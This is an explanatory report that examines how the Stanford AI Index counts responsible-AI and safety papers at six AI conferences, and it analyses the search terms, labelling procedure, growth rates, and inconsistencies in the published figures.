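# Growth of responsible-AI and safety papers at major AI conferences

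## What does the AI Index count, and how does it classify a paper?

The AI Index is an annual report on trends in artificial intelligence. A team at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces it under a steering committee of academics and people from companies such as Google, Anthropic and Salesforce. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition and, like earlier ones, mostly covers the previous year. One chapter covers responsible AI, the Index's umbrella term for work on making AI fair, private, transparent, explainable, secure and safe.

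In that chapter, the team counts the responsible-AI papers accepted at six AI conferences each year. The count rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the chapter in the 2025 edition, Reuel (2025) takes the rise as a sign of "the growing importance of RAI [responsible AI] within the AI research community". Whether the count supports that interpretation depends first on how the team selects papers, which it does by searching for 62 terms and checking the results.

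### The six conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. Four of the six are general conferences, which take papers on all of AI or machine learning: AAAI (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). NeurIPS (2024) reported 4,037 papers accepted to its main track, ICLR (2025) reported 3,704 accepted papers and ICML (2025) reported 3,260.

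The other two are specialist conferences and far smaller. FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES covers AI, ethics and society. FAccT's organizers say in its *List of accepted papers* that the program includes law, the social sciences, the humanities and policy as well as computer science and statistics. Plenty of responsible-AI research appears outside these six conferences, and Reuel warns that the privacy figures in particular are probably too low because some privacy papers go to security and privacy conferences instead.

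All six conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read and assess each submitted paper. At FAccT, an area chair responsible for a batch of papers then summarizes the reviews, and the program chairs use the summary to make a decision. The general conferences accept a minority of submissions. NeurIPS accepted about 26 percent in 2024, and ICLR accepted 32 percent in 2025. Some submissions never reach a decision. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355. Authors withdrew 5,042, and the organizers removed 779 for breaking the rules. Researchers can revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference, so a count of submissions could include the same work two or three times. Counting only accepted papers mostly avoids this.

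### The four categories

Reuel defines six aspects of responsible AI and merges them into four categories, which are the topic labels for papers. The examples are all about an imaginary platform that analyzes patients' medical data and recommends treatments.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | People's right to keep personal data confidential and to decide on its use; rules that keep datasets sound, accessible and properly licensed | Patients agree before anyone uses their data to train a tumor detector |
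| Fairness and bias | Algorithms that do not discriminate and that allow for the needs of different groups | Patients from every demographic group get equally good recommendations |
| Transparency and explainability | Openness about a system's data, design and operation; reasons for its outputs that users can follow | Doctors and patients can see why the platform recommends a treatment |
| Security and safety | Protection of AI systems against threats, limits on harm from misuse, and control of built-in risks such as unreliability | The operator guards the platform against cyberattacks and makes sure it works reliably |

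These definitions have changed between editions. The 2024 version of the chapter, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), included "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems" under security and safety. The 2025 version replaced that phrase with the monitoring and management of safety-critical systems. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) replaced the six aspects with fourteen, arranged in three layers. Safety is now separate from security, and its definition extends to mental well-being, political systems and human rights. Human oversight and environmental sustainability have their own entries.

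None of this changed the count. The team still sorts papers into the same four categories, and it has printed the same search terms in all three editions, apart from a hyphen in "non-discrimination". The search terms are therefore a better guide than the definition to what the "security and safety" figure measures.

### From search term to label

Reuel describes the procedure in a short appendix to the 2025 chapter, and credits Andrew Shi with leading the analysis. It has four steps:

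1. The team scrapes the conferences' websites, or the online repositories that hold their papers. Scraping means collecting the contents of web pages with software.
2. It searches for papers that contain any of a fixed set of terms. There are four lists of terms, one for each category, and a hit suggests that the paper may belong in that category.
3. People go through the hits by hand to confirm the category.
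4. The paper gets its label, or more than one label if it fits more than one category.

The lists are short enough to give in full. The order here is different from the Index's and puts related terms together.

| Category | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance (16) | data privacy, differential privacy, inference privacy, privacy by design, privacy-preserving; anonymity, confidentiality; data protection, data breach, secure data storage; data governance, data ethics, data integrity, data transparency, trustworthy data curation; machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) |
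| Fairness and bias (16) | unfair, unfairness; algorithmic fairness, group fairness, individual fairness, representational fairness; fairness and bias, bias detection, bias mitigation; discrimination, nondiscrimination; justice, equity in AI; fair ML, fair data practices, ethical algorithm design |
| Transparency and explainability (15) | transparency, algorithmic transparency; explainability, model explainability, explainable AI, xAI, explainable models; interpretability, interpretable models; causality, causal reasoning; audit, auditing; outcome explanation, human-understandable decisions |
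| Security and safety (15) | safety; security, cybersecurity, security ethics; attacks, adversarial attack, adversarial learning; red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points), ethical hacking; threat detection, vulnerability assessment, fraud detection, forensic analysis; AI incident, audits |

Some terms are much broader than others. "Safety", "attacks", "justice" and "causality" are ordinary words that appear in all kinds of papers, so most of the sorting there must be left to the people doing the check. Hardly any author would write "trustworthy data curation". The appendix labels the last list "Security" alone, and the only term in it that mentions safety is "safety" itself. The plural "audits" counts toward security, while "audit" and "auditing" count toward transparency, so on a literal reading one letter can change a paper's candidate label.

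The appendix omits several details needed to repeat the count. The most important is which part of a paper the team searches. Searching full texts would produce far more hits than searching titles, and far more false ones, because a full paper runs to thousands of words and usually has a section on related work that names many neighboring topics. It is also unclear how the software matches terms. The list includes both "unfair" and "unfairness", which hints at whole-word matching, since a search for the letters "unfair" would already find "unfairness". Finally, Reuel does not specify whether the search covers tracks other than the main one, such as the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which accepted 460 papers in 2024, compared with 4,037 in the main track.

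The human check is just as hard to judge from outside. Reuel doesn't say how many hits the checkers rejected, so readers can't tell whether the count rests largely on their judgment or is close to a raw keyword count. Reuel also doesn't say how many people did the checking, what instructions they had, or how far they agreed. Researchers usually measure agreement by having two people label the same sample separately. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much the total would change if a different team did the work.

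### The change in the 2026 edition

For the 2026 edition, the team changed the third step. According to Stanford HAI, people now check only the papers found through the most ambiguous terms. For the rest, a large language model labels whether each paper fits the category, based on its title and abstract. This is a reasonable way to save labor as the number of papers grows, but the appendix does not name the model, reproduce the prompt, or report any comparison between the model's labels and those of human checkers.

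The example given of an ambiguous term is "bias", but the 62 terms include that word only within longer phrases such as "bias mitigation". Either the search breaks phrases into single words or the printed lists are incomplete.

The new check probably applies only to papers from 2025. The yearly totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the 2025 and 2026 editions, which would be very unlikely if the team had put the older papers through a different filter. The team did revise some of the older country data. For 2024, the 2025 edition has 669 papers from the United States and 268 from China, while the 2026 edition has 788 and 322, with the worldwide total unchanged at 1,278. A new rule for papers with authors in several countries could explain this, though the Index includes no explanation. The latest increase in the worldwide total, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025, therefore compares a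 count checked entirely by people with one checked largely by a language model. This could make the increase look larger or smaller than it was.

### One paper, several labels

A paper that deals with both privacy and fairness gets both labels. It counts once in the yearly total and once in each category, so the category figures add up to more than the total. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 641 papers on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance. That makes 1,756 labels on 1,521 papers. The sum of the categories exceeds the total by 235, or about 15 percent, so at most 235 papers had more than one label.

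### Submissions or accepted papers?

The AI Index is inconsistent about whether it counts submitted or accepted papers. In the 2024 edition, Reuel reports 39 "submissions" on privacy and data governance for 2019, then 124, 150, 92 and 213 for the years to 2023. The 2025 edition charts the same numbers for those years as privacy papers "accepted" at the same conferences. Both editions also give the same 2023 totals for transparency (393) and security (276). Within the 2025 chapter, Reuel writes of "accepted" papers in one paragraph and "submissions" in another, and describes the shares by conference as accepted papers relative to total submissions. The difference matters because the general conferences receive three or four times as many papers as they accept.

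The Index's responsible-AI share should be read as a percentage of accepted papers, as the conferences' own figures show. The 2025 edition puts the share at NeurIPS in 2024 at 9.02 percent. NeurIPS accepted 4,037 of the 15,671 papers submitted to its main track that year. Of the accepted papers, 9.02 percent is about 364, well below the 1,278 responsible-AI papers that the Index found at all six conferences together. The same share of submissions would be about 1,413, which exceeds that total.

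The NeurIPS papers that a scraper could have found suggest the same conclusion. The conference publishes rejected papers only if their authors opt in, as the statistics site Paper Copilot's *neurips 2024 statistics* explains, and few do. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview* shows 201 rejected papers and 4,035 accepted ones.

ICLR is the conference where the Index could plausibly have counted submissions instead of accepted papers, because ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones. The 2025 figures make this unlikely. The Index gives ICLR a share of 7.62 percent, which is about 282 of its 3,704 accepted papers or 884 of its 11,603 submissions. ICML's share comes to about 249 papers, and NeurIPS would add about 322 even if it was no bigger in 2025 than in 2024. If the ICLR count were 884, that would leave about 65 of the year's 1,521 papers for AAAI, AIES and FAccT combined.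 At its share of 8 percent, AAAI alone would reach 65 with about 800 accepted papers, and it accepts far more than that.

### An invented paper

Suppose a team of medical AI researchers has a paper accepted at ICML under the title "Who Pays for Privacy? Noise and Error in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis", with this abstract:

> Hospitals train diagnostic models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can recover a patient's record from the model. We audit five chest X-ray classifiers and find that the noise reduces accuracy most in the smallest patient groups. We propose a weighting scheme that closes two-thirds of the gap in group fairness at the same level of privacy, and discuss what this means for patient safety.

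If the search covers abstracts, this paper's abstract contains a keyword from every list. "Differential privacy" makes the paper a candidate for privacy and data governance, "group fairness" for fairness and bias, "auditing" for transparency and explainability, and "safety" for security and safety.

A checker then reviews the labels. Any checker would confirm privacy and fairness, because the paper is about both. The security label should be removed, since the paper mentions patient safety only once, in passing, and doesn't discuss threats, misuse or reliability controls. The transparency label is less clear. The paper audits five models, but it measures their error rates and doesn't explain how they reach a diagnosis. Checkers might disagree about whether to keep the label, and the published procedure has no rule for deciding. A language model under the 2026 procedure would have to make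 the same choice from the same title and abstract.

With two labels, the paper adds one each to the yearly total, the privacy figure and the fairness figure. The third label would also add one to the transparency figure, without changing the total. If the team searches only titles, however, the paper may not count at all. Its title contains none of the 62 terms, because "privacy" by itself is not on the list.

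## How fast have the counts grown, overall and by topic?

The number of responsible-AI papers at the six conferences has risen every year since the series began in 2019, and in 2025 it was 4.6 times the 2019 figure. The 2025 figure comes from the 2026 AI Index report, which was released on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report Released* (2026).

| Year | Papers | Added since previous year | Growth |
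|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | – | – |
| 2020 | 489 | 160 | 49% |
| 2021 | 644 | 155 | 32% |
| 2022 | 696 | 52 | 8% |
| 2023 | 992 | 296 | 43% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 286 | 29% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 243 | 19% |

Average annual growth is the constant yearly rate that would turn the first value of a series into the last:

average annual growth = (last value ÷ first value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

The count grew from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, which is 29 percent a year ((1,521 ÷ 329)^(1/6) − 1). At that rate, it doubles in about 2.7 years. From 2019 to 2024, the rate was 31 percent a year. Starting from 2020 instead of 2019 lowers the rate through 2025 to 25 percent, because the biggest percentage jump came in the first year.

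The count rose every year, but annual growth ranged from 8 to 49 percent, so Reuel's description in the 2025 edition, "a steady annual rise since 2019", overstates how even the growth was. Growth was weakest in 2022, when the number of privacy papers fell by 58 and the other three topics grew. Growth looks more regular over longer periods, at 28 percent a year from 2019 to 2022 and 30 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

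Growth has slowed for two years in a row, both in percentage terms and in the number of papers added. The 2025 rate of 19 percent is the least certain of the six because a language model probably took over most of the checking that year.

### The four topics

The topic figures move around much more than the total.

| Topic | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
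| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |

Only the number of fairness papers rose every year. Privacy papers fell in 2022 and 2024, transparency papers in 2024, and security and safety papers in 2023. The fall in security and safety papers is odd, because in the 2024 edition Reuel describes 2023 as a year of "significant debate" about the security and safety of AI systems. This could be partly because researchers write conference papers months before they appear.

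The largest shift came in 2024. Fairness papers nearly doubled, from 212 to 408, as did security papers, from 276 to 521. Privacy papers fell from 213 to 186 and transparency papers from 393 to 355. Reuel takes the two increases as signs of growing interest among researchers. That may be right, but the changes are harder to interpret because both declines came entirely from NeurIPS, according to the breakdown by conference in the same chapter.

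| Topic | NeurIPS, 2023 | NeurIPS, 2024 | Other five, 2023 | Other five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 160 | 71 | 53 | 115 |
| Fairness and bias | 46 | 83 | 166 | 325 |
| Transparency and explainability | 183 | 83 | 210 | 272 |
| Security and safety | 88 | 177 | 188 | 344 |

At the other five conferences, all four topics grew. The rise in fairness papers was broad, and AAAI's count alone rose from 36 to 100. For transparency, the unusual year at NeurIPS seems to be 2023 rather than 2024, since the conference had 89 papers on the topic in 2022, 183 in 2023 and 83 in 2024.

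The privacy and security counts at NeurIPS moved in opposite directions in four of the five year-to-year changes from 2019 to 2024. Privacy papers numbered 32, 97, 105, 48, 160 and 71, and security papers numbered 71, 24, 43, 152, 88 and 177. In 2024, privacy fell by 89 papers and security rose by 89. Their combined count was steadier, rising from 103 in 2019 to 121, 148, 200 and 248, then staying at 248 in 2024.

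One possible explanation is that the checkers sorted papers between the two topics differently from year to year. A paper about an attack that extracts personal data from a trained model, for example, could reasonably go under either. Another is that someone swapped the two columns in some years. The Index mentions neither possibility, and the pattern could still be a coincidence. But if the two NeurIPS figures for 2023 were swapped, privacy papers at all six conferences would have risen in 2024, from 141 to 186, and security papers would have grown by 50 percent instead of 89 percent. One-year changes in either topic therefore deserve little weight.

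The 2025 edition also overstates the decline in privacy papers. Reuel puts it at 14.5 percent, but the count fell from 213 in 2023 to 186 in 2024, a drop of 12.7 percent. The error probably came from dividing the difference of 27 papers by the 2024 count instead of the 2023 count. The 2024 edition understates the previous year's increase. Reuel calls 213 privacy papers "nearly double" the 92 of the year before, but 213 is 2.3 times as many.

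### Is security and safety growing fastest?

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI states that security and safety "has become the largest and fastest growing area of RAI research".

Security and safety had the most papers of any topic in every year except 2023, when transparency had 393 papers to its 276.

In 2025, privacy papers increased by 33 percent, security papers by 23 percent, transparency papers by 14 percent and fairness papers by 13 percent. Calling security the "fastest growing" topic that year is therefore wrong if the phrase refers to percentages, and the paragraph that makes this claim includes both the security and privacy figures. Security did add the most papers, 120 against 62 for privacy, 54 for fairness and 50 for transparency. The paragraph ends with the more careful, and correct, claim that security has grown the most since 2019 "in absolute terms". It gained 479 papers,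 and fairness came second with 405.

Security added the most papers but grew the slowest, which can easily happen when a topic starts out large. It had 162 papers in 2019, nearly three times as many as fairness and more than four times as many as privacy. Since then it has grown by an average of 26 percent a year, compared with 29 percent for transparency, 36 percent for privacy and 42 percent for fairness.

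The ranking does depend on where the comparison begins. The next table divides each topic's 2025 figure by its figure in an earlier year.

| Starting year | Privacy | Fairness | Transparency | Security and safety | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.36 | 8.11 | 4.55 | 3.96 | Fairness |
| 2020 | 2.00 | 4.71 | 3.02 | 3.82 | Fairness |
| 2021 | 1.65 | 3.08 | 2.14 | 2.98 | Fairness |
| 2022 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 1.75 | 2.25 | Fairness |
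| 2023 | 1.16 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 2.32 | Security and safety |
| 2024 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.23 | Privacy |

Security shows the fastest growth only when measured from 2023, a year when its count dipped. Security papers more than doubled over the next two years, which could support the 2026 edition's wording, but the size of that rebound depends on the doubtful NeurIPS figures for 2023.

The number of security papers has quadrupled since 2019, but their share of the total has fallen. Of the counted papers, 49 percent were labeled as security in 2019, 28 percent in 2023, and 42 percent in 2025. The share labeled as fairness rose from 17 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2025.

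### The effect of double labels on growth

Some papers have more than one label, so the four topic counts add up to more than the number of papers. This gap has widened over time.

| Year | Papers | Labels | Labels in excess of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 347 | 5% |
| 2020 | 489 | 524 | 7% |
| 2021 | 644 | 704 | 9% |
| 2022 | 696 | 777 | 12% |
| 2023 | 992 | 1,094 | 10% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 1,470 | 15% |
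| 2025 | 1,521 | 1,756 | 15% |

Adding up the topic counts therefore overstates both the number of papers and their growth. The number of topic labels increased 5.1-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the number of papers increased 4.6-fold. In 2024 alone, labels grew by 34 percent and papers by 29 percent.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI stacks the four topics in a single column for each year, prints the sum at the top, and labels the axis as the number of responsible-AI papers. A reader who misses the footnote about double labels could easily mistake that sum for the number of papers accepted.

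The overlap may be growing because researchers are writing more papers that combine topics, such as studies of how privacy protections affect fairness, or because the people doing the check now assign second labels more readily. Either way, some of the growth within individual topics comes from extra labels on papers that would have counted in the total anyway.

### Earlier figures for 2018

The six-conference series has no value for 2018. Two older editions, Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2022) and *Technical AI Ethics* (2023), include figures for that year, but only for FAccT and NeurIPS, and they measure different things.

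According to the older editions, FAccT accepted 71 submissions in 2018, 166 in 2019, 244 in 2020, 302 in 2021 and 772 in 2022. Stanford HAI concludes that accepted submissions rose tenfold over this period, and treats this as evidence of increased interest in AI ethics.

The Index's figures for 2018 to 2021 add up to 783, which is far too high to be a count of papers. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found 224 papers in the complete proceedings for those years, 38 of which were only extended abstracts.

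The 2022 edition's text explains the difference. Stanford HAI writes that 53 authors listed an industry affiliation in 2021, and the chart has the same 53 in its industry category. The chart must therefore count authors, even though its axis reads "number of papers". A single paper can add several authors to that count. ACM FAccT (2018) announced the conference's first meeting under its original name, FAT*, and the first contributed paper in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), is about discrimination in online advertising and has at least seven authors. A tenfold increase in authors could come partly from larger teams, so it doesn't establish a tenfold increase in papers.

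For NeurIPS 2018, Stanford HAI counted 125 papers on fairness and bias, 79 on privacy, 39 on causal reasoning and 17 on interpretability. For fairness and privacy, it counted main-track papers with a relevant word in the title, then added the papers accepted at workshops on the topic. Workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, supplied 109 of the 125 fairness papers. The six-conference count does not appear to include workshop papers. A count that includes them can rise or fall because the organizers chose different workshops that year, a problem that Stanford HAI acknowledges for interpretability.

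Both methods cover 2019. For that year, the older method counts 114 fairness papers and 88 privacy papers at NeurIPS alone, while the newer one counts 57 and 39 at all six conferences combined.

The two methods still disagree when workshops are excluded. For NeurIPS, the older method gives 36 fairness papers and 13 privacy papers, while the newer one gives 15 and 32. Because the older count is higher for fairness but lower for privacy, no single correction factor would make the two match. The word "bias" probably accounts for some of the difference, since it also has technical meanings in statistics unrelated to discrimination.

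The older editions also have no NeurIPS figures for security and safety, which made up about half of the later series in 2019. The 2018 figures add up to 331, but this total can't be compared with the 329 papers counted for 2019 because it mixes FAccT authors with NeurIPS workshop papers and leaves out the other four conferences. The similar totals therefore don't show that responsible-AI research was flat between those years.

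## Has this research grown faster than AI research as a whole?

The number of responsible-AI papers at the six conferences has grown much faster than the number of AI publications overall. It has grown only somewhat faster than the conferences themselves, and in 2025 it grew more slowly than they did. The two comparisons differ because the leading conferences have expanded far faster than the rest of AI publishing.

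### Compared with all AI publications

The number of AI publications overall rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8 percent a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2024 it grew by 6.3 percent, while the number of responsible-AI papers at the six conferences grew by 28.8 percent.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) bases this total on OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly papers. The team runs the English-language publications that OpenAlex files under computer science through the CSO Classifier, a program that assigns topics using details such as the title and abstract. The program looks for exact matches with a list of 15,000 topics and compares words by meaning to catch topics that a paper implies without naming. It then filters out stray results and adds broader subject areas. The team acknowledges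 that the restriction to computer science may leave out AI-related work in fields such as the social sciences.

The six-conference count grew 3.9-fold from 2019 to 2024, while AI publications grew 2.5-fold from 2013 to 2024. The Index plots a 2019 value for AI publications but doesn't print it, so an exact comparison from 2019 onward isn't possible. Even if all the growth in AI publications had come after 2019, though, the six-conference count would still have grown faster. The two can be compared directly over 2023 and 2024, when AI publications increased by about 27 percent, including 19.7 percent in 2023 alone, and the six-conference count increased by 84 percent.

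Totals from the 2024 edition don't belong in this series because they come from a different source. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives a total of 242,290 AI publications for 2022, up just 1.1 percent on the year before. That figure came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and included publications in Chinese. The AI Index team switched to OpenAlex a year later. The OpenAlex total for 2023 is 242,740, up 19.7 percent, which implies about 203,000 for 2022. That is 16 percent below CSET's figure, though the team described the differences as slight. Comparing CSET's 2022 total with OpenAlex's 2023 total would wrongly suggest that AI research barely grew in 2023.

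### Why the total is a poor yardstick

Conference papers are a minority of AI publications. For 2024, Stanford HAI reports about 124,000 journal articles, 62,500 papers in repositories (websites where researchers post work, often before peer review) and 62,000 conference papers. The main tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 8,907 papers that year, equal to 3.5 percent of all AI publications.

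Those conferences were growing at a very different pace from AI research as a whole. ICML accepted 43 percent more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so any topic that merely kept its share of ICML, whether responsible AI, robotics or optimization, would have appeared to grow almost seven times as fast as AI research.

The 2024 total may also be incomplete. In the 2025 edition, conference papers make up 34.3 percent of the 2023 total, or about 83,000. A fall to 62,000 the next year is hard to believe when the big conferences were growing so fast. Stanford HAI warns that some papers may still be listed under repositories because the catalog has not yet recorded where they were published. The share of publications with no known country also rose from 21 to 39 percent, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the catalog's coverage. Papers filed under the wrong type would not affect the total,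 but missing records would, so the 6.3 percent figure is somewhat uncertain.

Comparing against conference papers alone is a closer match, and it suggests the opposite. Stanford HAI reports CSET counts of 22,727 AI conference papers in 2020, 31,629 in 2021 and 41,174 in 2022, an increase of 81 percent in two years. The six-conference count rose by 42 percent over the same period. CSET's figures cover all AI conferences and end in 2022, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it shows how much the answer depends on which publications are used for comparison. The ideal comparison would count responsible-AI papers across the whole OpenAlex catalog. The 2025 edition breaks AI publications down by topic, but responsible AI isn't among the ten topics it charts.

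### Compared with the conferences themselves

A conference can publish more responsible-AI papers by accepting more papers overall or by giving responsible AI a larger share of them:

responsible-AI papers = accepted papers × share

ICLR is the clearest example of the number of responsible-AI papers rising while their share stayed almost the same. The conference accepted 3,704 papers in 2025, 1,444 more than in 2024. That implies 2,260 papers in 2024, and Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* gives the same total. The responsible-AI share was 7.56 percent in 2024 and 7.62 percent in 2025, which works out to about 171 and 282 papers, an increase of 65 percent.

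The same calculation works for NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers out of 21,575 submissions. The program chairs give the same number of submissions for the main program in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), while NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) has a separate figure of 1,995 for the datasets track. The 5,290 papers thus appear to be main-track papers only, comparable with the 4,037 of 2024. ICML's 2024 total comes from a list posted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

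| Conference | Accepted, 2024 | Share | Responsible-AI papers | Accepted, 2025 | Share | Responsible-AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 4,037 | 9.02% | 364 | 5,290 | 7.98% | 422 |
| ICML | 2,610 | 8.24% | 215 | 3,260 | 7.65% | 249 |
| ICLR | 2,260 | 7.56% | 171 | 3,704 | 7.62% | 282 |
| All three | 8,907 | 8.42% | 750 | 12,254 | 7.78% | 953 |

At these three conferences, accepted papers grew by 38 percent and responsible-AI papers by 27 percent. The conferences' expansion accounts for all of the growth in responsible-AI papers, which would have been larger if their share of accepted papers had not fallen. The remaining responsible-AI papers, at AAAI, AIES and FAccT, rose 8 percent, from about 528 to 568.

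The table is based on the assumption that the Index leaves out the NeurIPS datasets track. The topic labels support this. NeurIPS papers received 414 labels in 2024, an average of 1.14 for each of the 364 papers in the table. This is close to the average of 1.15 across all six conferences. Including the datasets track would raise the number of NeurIPS papers to 406 and lower their average to 1.02.

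### Growth since 2019

A full split from 2019 onward would need the number of papers each conference accepted each year. A complete series was available only for ICML, again from the *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* thread, whose 2025 figure matches the official one. ICML can therefore serve as a rough stand-in for the other five. The last column divides the growth of the six-conference count by ICML's growth, so a number above 1 means that responsible-AI papers have grown faster than ICML's total since 2019.

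| Year | Papers accepted at ICML | ICML growth since 2019 | Growth of six-conference count since 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 773 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2020 | 1,088 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.06 |
| 2021 | 1,184 | 1.53 | 1.96 | 1.28 |
| 2022 | 1,235 | 1.60 | 2.12 | 1.32 |
| 2023 | 1,827 | 2.36 | 3.02 | 1.28 |
| 2024 | 2,610 | 3.38 | 3.88 | 1.15 |
| 2025 | 3,260 | 4.22 | 4.62 | 1.10 |

On this measure, responsible AI gained an early lead while ICML was growing slowly, then lost most of it when ICML's growth sped up. By 2025 the lead was 10 percent. From 2019 to 2025, the six-conference count of responsible-AI papers grew by 29 percent a year, and ICML grew by 27 percent.

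The two factors multiply, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. The part of the growth that conference size explains is:

log(growth in accepted papers) ÷ log(growth in responsible-AI papers)

If the six conferences together grew at the same rate as ICML, their growth explains 90 percent of the increase in responsible-AI and safety papers from 2019 to 2024. The other 10 percent comes from an increase in these papers' share of all conference papers. For 2019 to 2025, the figures are 94 percent and 6 percent.

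The other conferences may have grown more slowly than ICML, but conference size would still explain most of the growth even if the estimate were quite far off. If accepted papers had only tripled by 2024, size would explain 81 percent of it. Size and this research's share of papers would have mattered equally between 2019 and 2025 only if accepted papers had grown 2.15-fold. ICML grew almost twice that much, and NeurIPS reports that its submissions grew 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575.

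The combined share across all six conferences also depends on their relative sizes. FAccT and AIES are small, but most of their papers count as responsible AI. When the general conferences grow faster than these two, the combined share falls even if the share at each conference stays the same.

### How flat are the shares?

Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI makes up about 8 percent of accepted work at each of the general conferences, "a proportion that has remained flat since 2019", but the published shares for individual conferences look far from flat.

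| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 13.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ICLR | – | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| AAAI | – | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| AIES | – | 63.3% | 54.7% |
| FAccT | – | 69.1% | 67.4% |

The dashes mark years for which the 2025 and 2026 editions plot the share but don't print the number. All shares are of accepted papers, not submissions.

From 2024 to 2025, the share of papers on responsible AI fell at every conference except ICLR, where it barely moved. It fell most steeply at AAAI, which would have had to accept 67 percent more papers overall to publish as many responsible-AI papers as in 2024.

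The opposite movements at NeurIPS and ICML in 2024 are the most suspicious. ICML's responsible-AI papers would have gone from about 62 to 215 in one year. Both conferences cover machine learning in general, and it's hard to see why researchers would suddenly favor the topic at one and neglect it at the other.

Combining the two conferences removes much of the jump. NeurIPS reports that 502 papers, or 3.77 percent of all submissions, went to ethics review in 2023. That implies about 13,300 submissions, including 987 to the datasets track. If the main track accepted papers at the same rate as in 2024, it accepted about 3,200, of which roughly 440 were on responsible AI. On that estimate, the combined share at NeurIPS and ICML fell from about 10.0 percent in 2023 to 8.7 percent in 2024 and 7.9 percent in 2025.

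2023 was probably the unusual year, because both conferences' shares stayed near their 2024 levels in 2025, even though a language model had taken over much of the checking by then. A real and lasting change in 2024 would produce the same pattern, but it would have to raise the share at one conference and lower it at the other. Inconsistent labeling seems more likely to me than two opposite shifts in research interests. A scraper that assigned some ICML papers to NeurIPS could also have contributed.

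These jumps also affect the headline growth rate. If ICML's share had been the same in 2023 as in 2024, the six-conference count would have grown by about 18 percent in 2024 instead of 29 percent. Applying the same correction to NeurIPS raises the figure to about 38 percent.

AAAI's fall is harder to judge because it coincided with the switch to a language model. The shares at the four general conferences had ranged from 7.6 to 13.4 percent in 2024, but ended up within half a percentage point of one another in 2025. A more uniform way of checking could explain this, but so could a real decline at AAAI, where the total number of fairness papers had nearly tripled the year before. The team could find out by running the 2024 papers through the 2025 procedure.

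### Two ways to read a flat share

Responsible AI's share of papers has held steady at around 8 percent, which is evidence against it having become a higher priority. If researchers had moved toward it from other topics, its share should have gone up. The rising number of papers isn't enough to show that they did, because most topics at these conferences must have grown too.

But keeping pace with the field's growth required many new papers. ICML had roughly 249 responsible-AI papers in 2025, equal to about a third of all the papers it accepted in 2019. If nearly all the researchers who entered the field during those years had worked on building more capable models, the share of responsible-AI papers would have fallen sharply.

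Whether the number of papers or their share of the field matters more depends on how well results carry over from one system to another. A method for deleting personal data from a trained model may work on many models, so more papers are useful regardless of how much else the field produces. But if new kinds of models keep failing in new ways, responsible-AI research has to grow with the rest of the field to keep up. In either case, the share is the better measure of researchers' priorities.

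The difference will matter more for the 2026 figures. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 papers, twice as many as in 2025, and ICLR accepted 5,355. If both keep their 2025 shares, together they will publish about 380 more responsible-AI papers than in 2025, a larger increase than all six conferences combined have had in any year so far. The total would rise by 25 percent even if the other four conferences' counts stayed the same.

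## How well do the counts measure work on AI safety?

The Index's security and safety figure is a poor measure of research on AI safety. Most of its search terms come from computer security, so the search favors papers about attacks on AI systems over papers about whether advanced models do what people want. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an independent count posted on the forum LessWrong, found that AI safety papers at three of the six conferences doubled in 2025. The Index's figure for all six rose by 23 percent.

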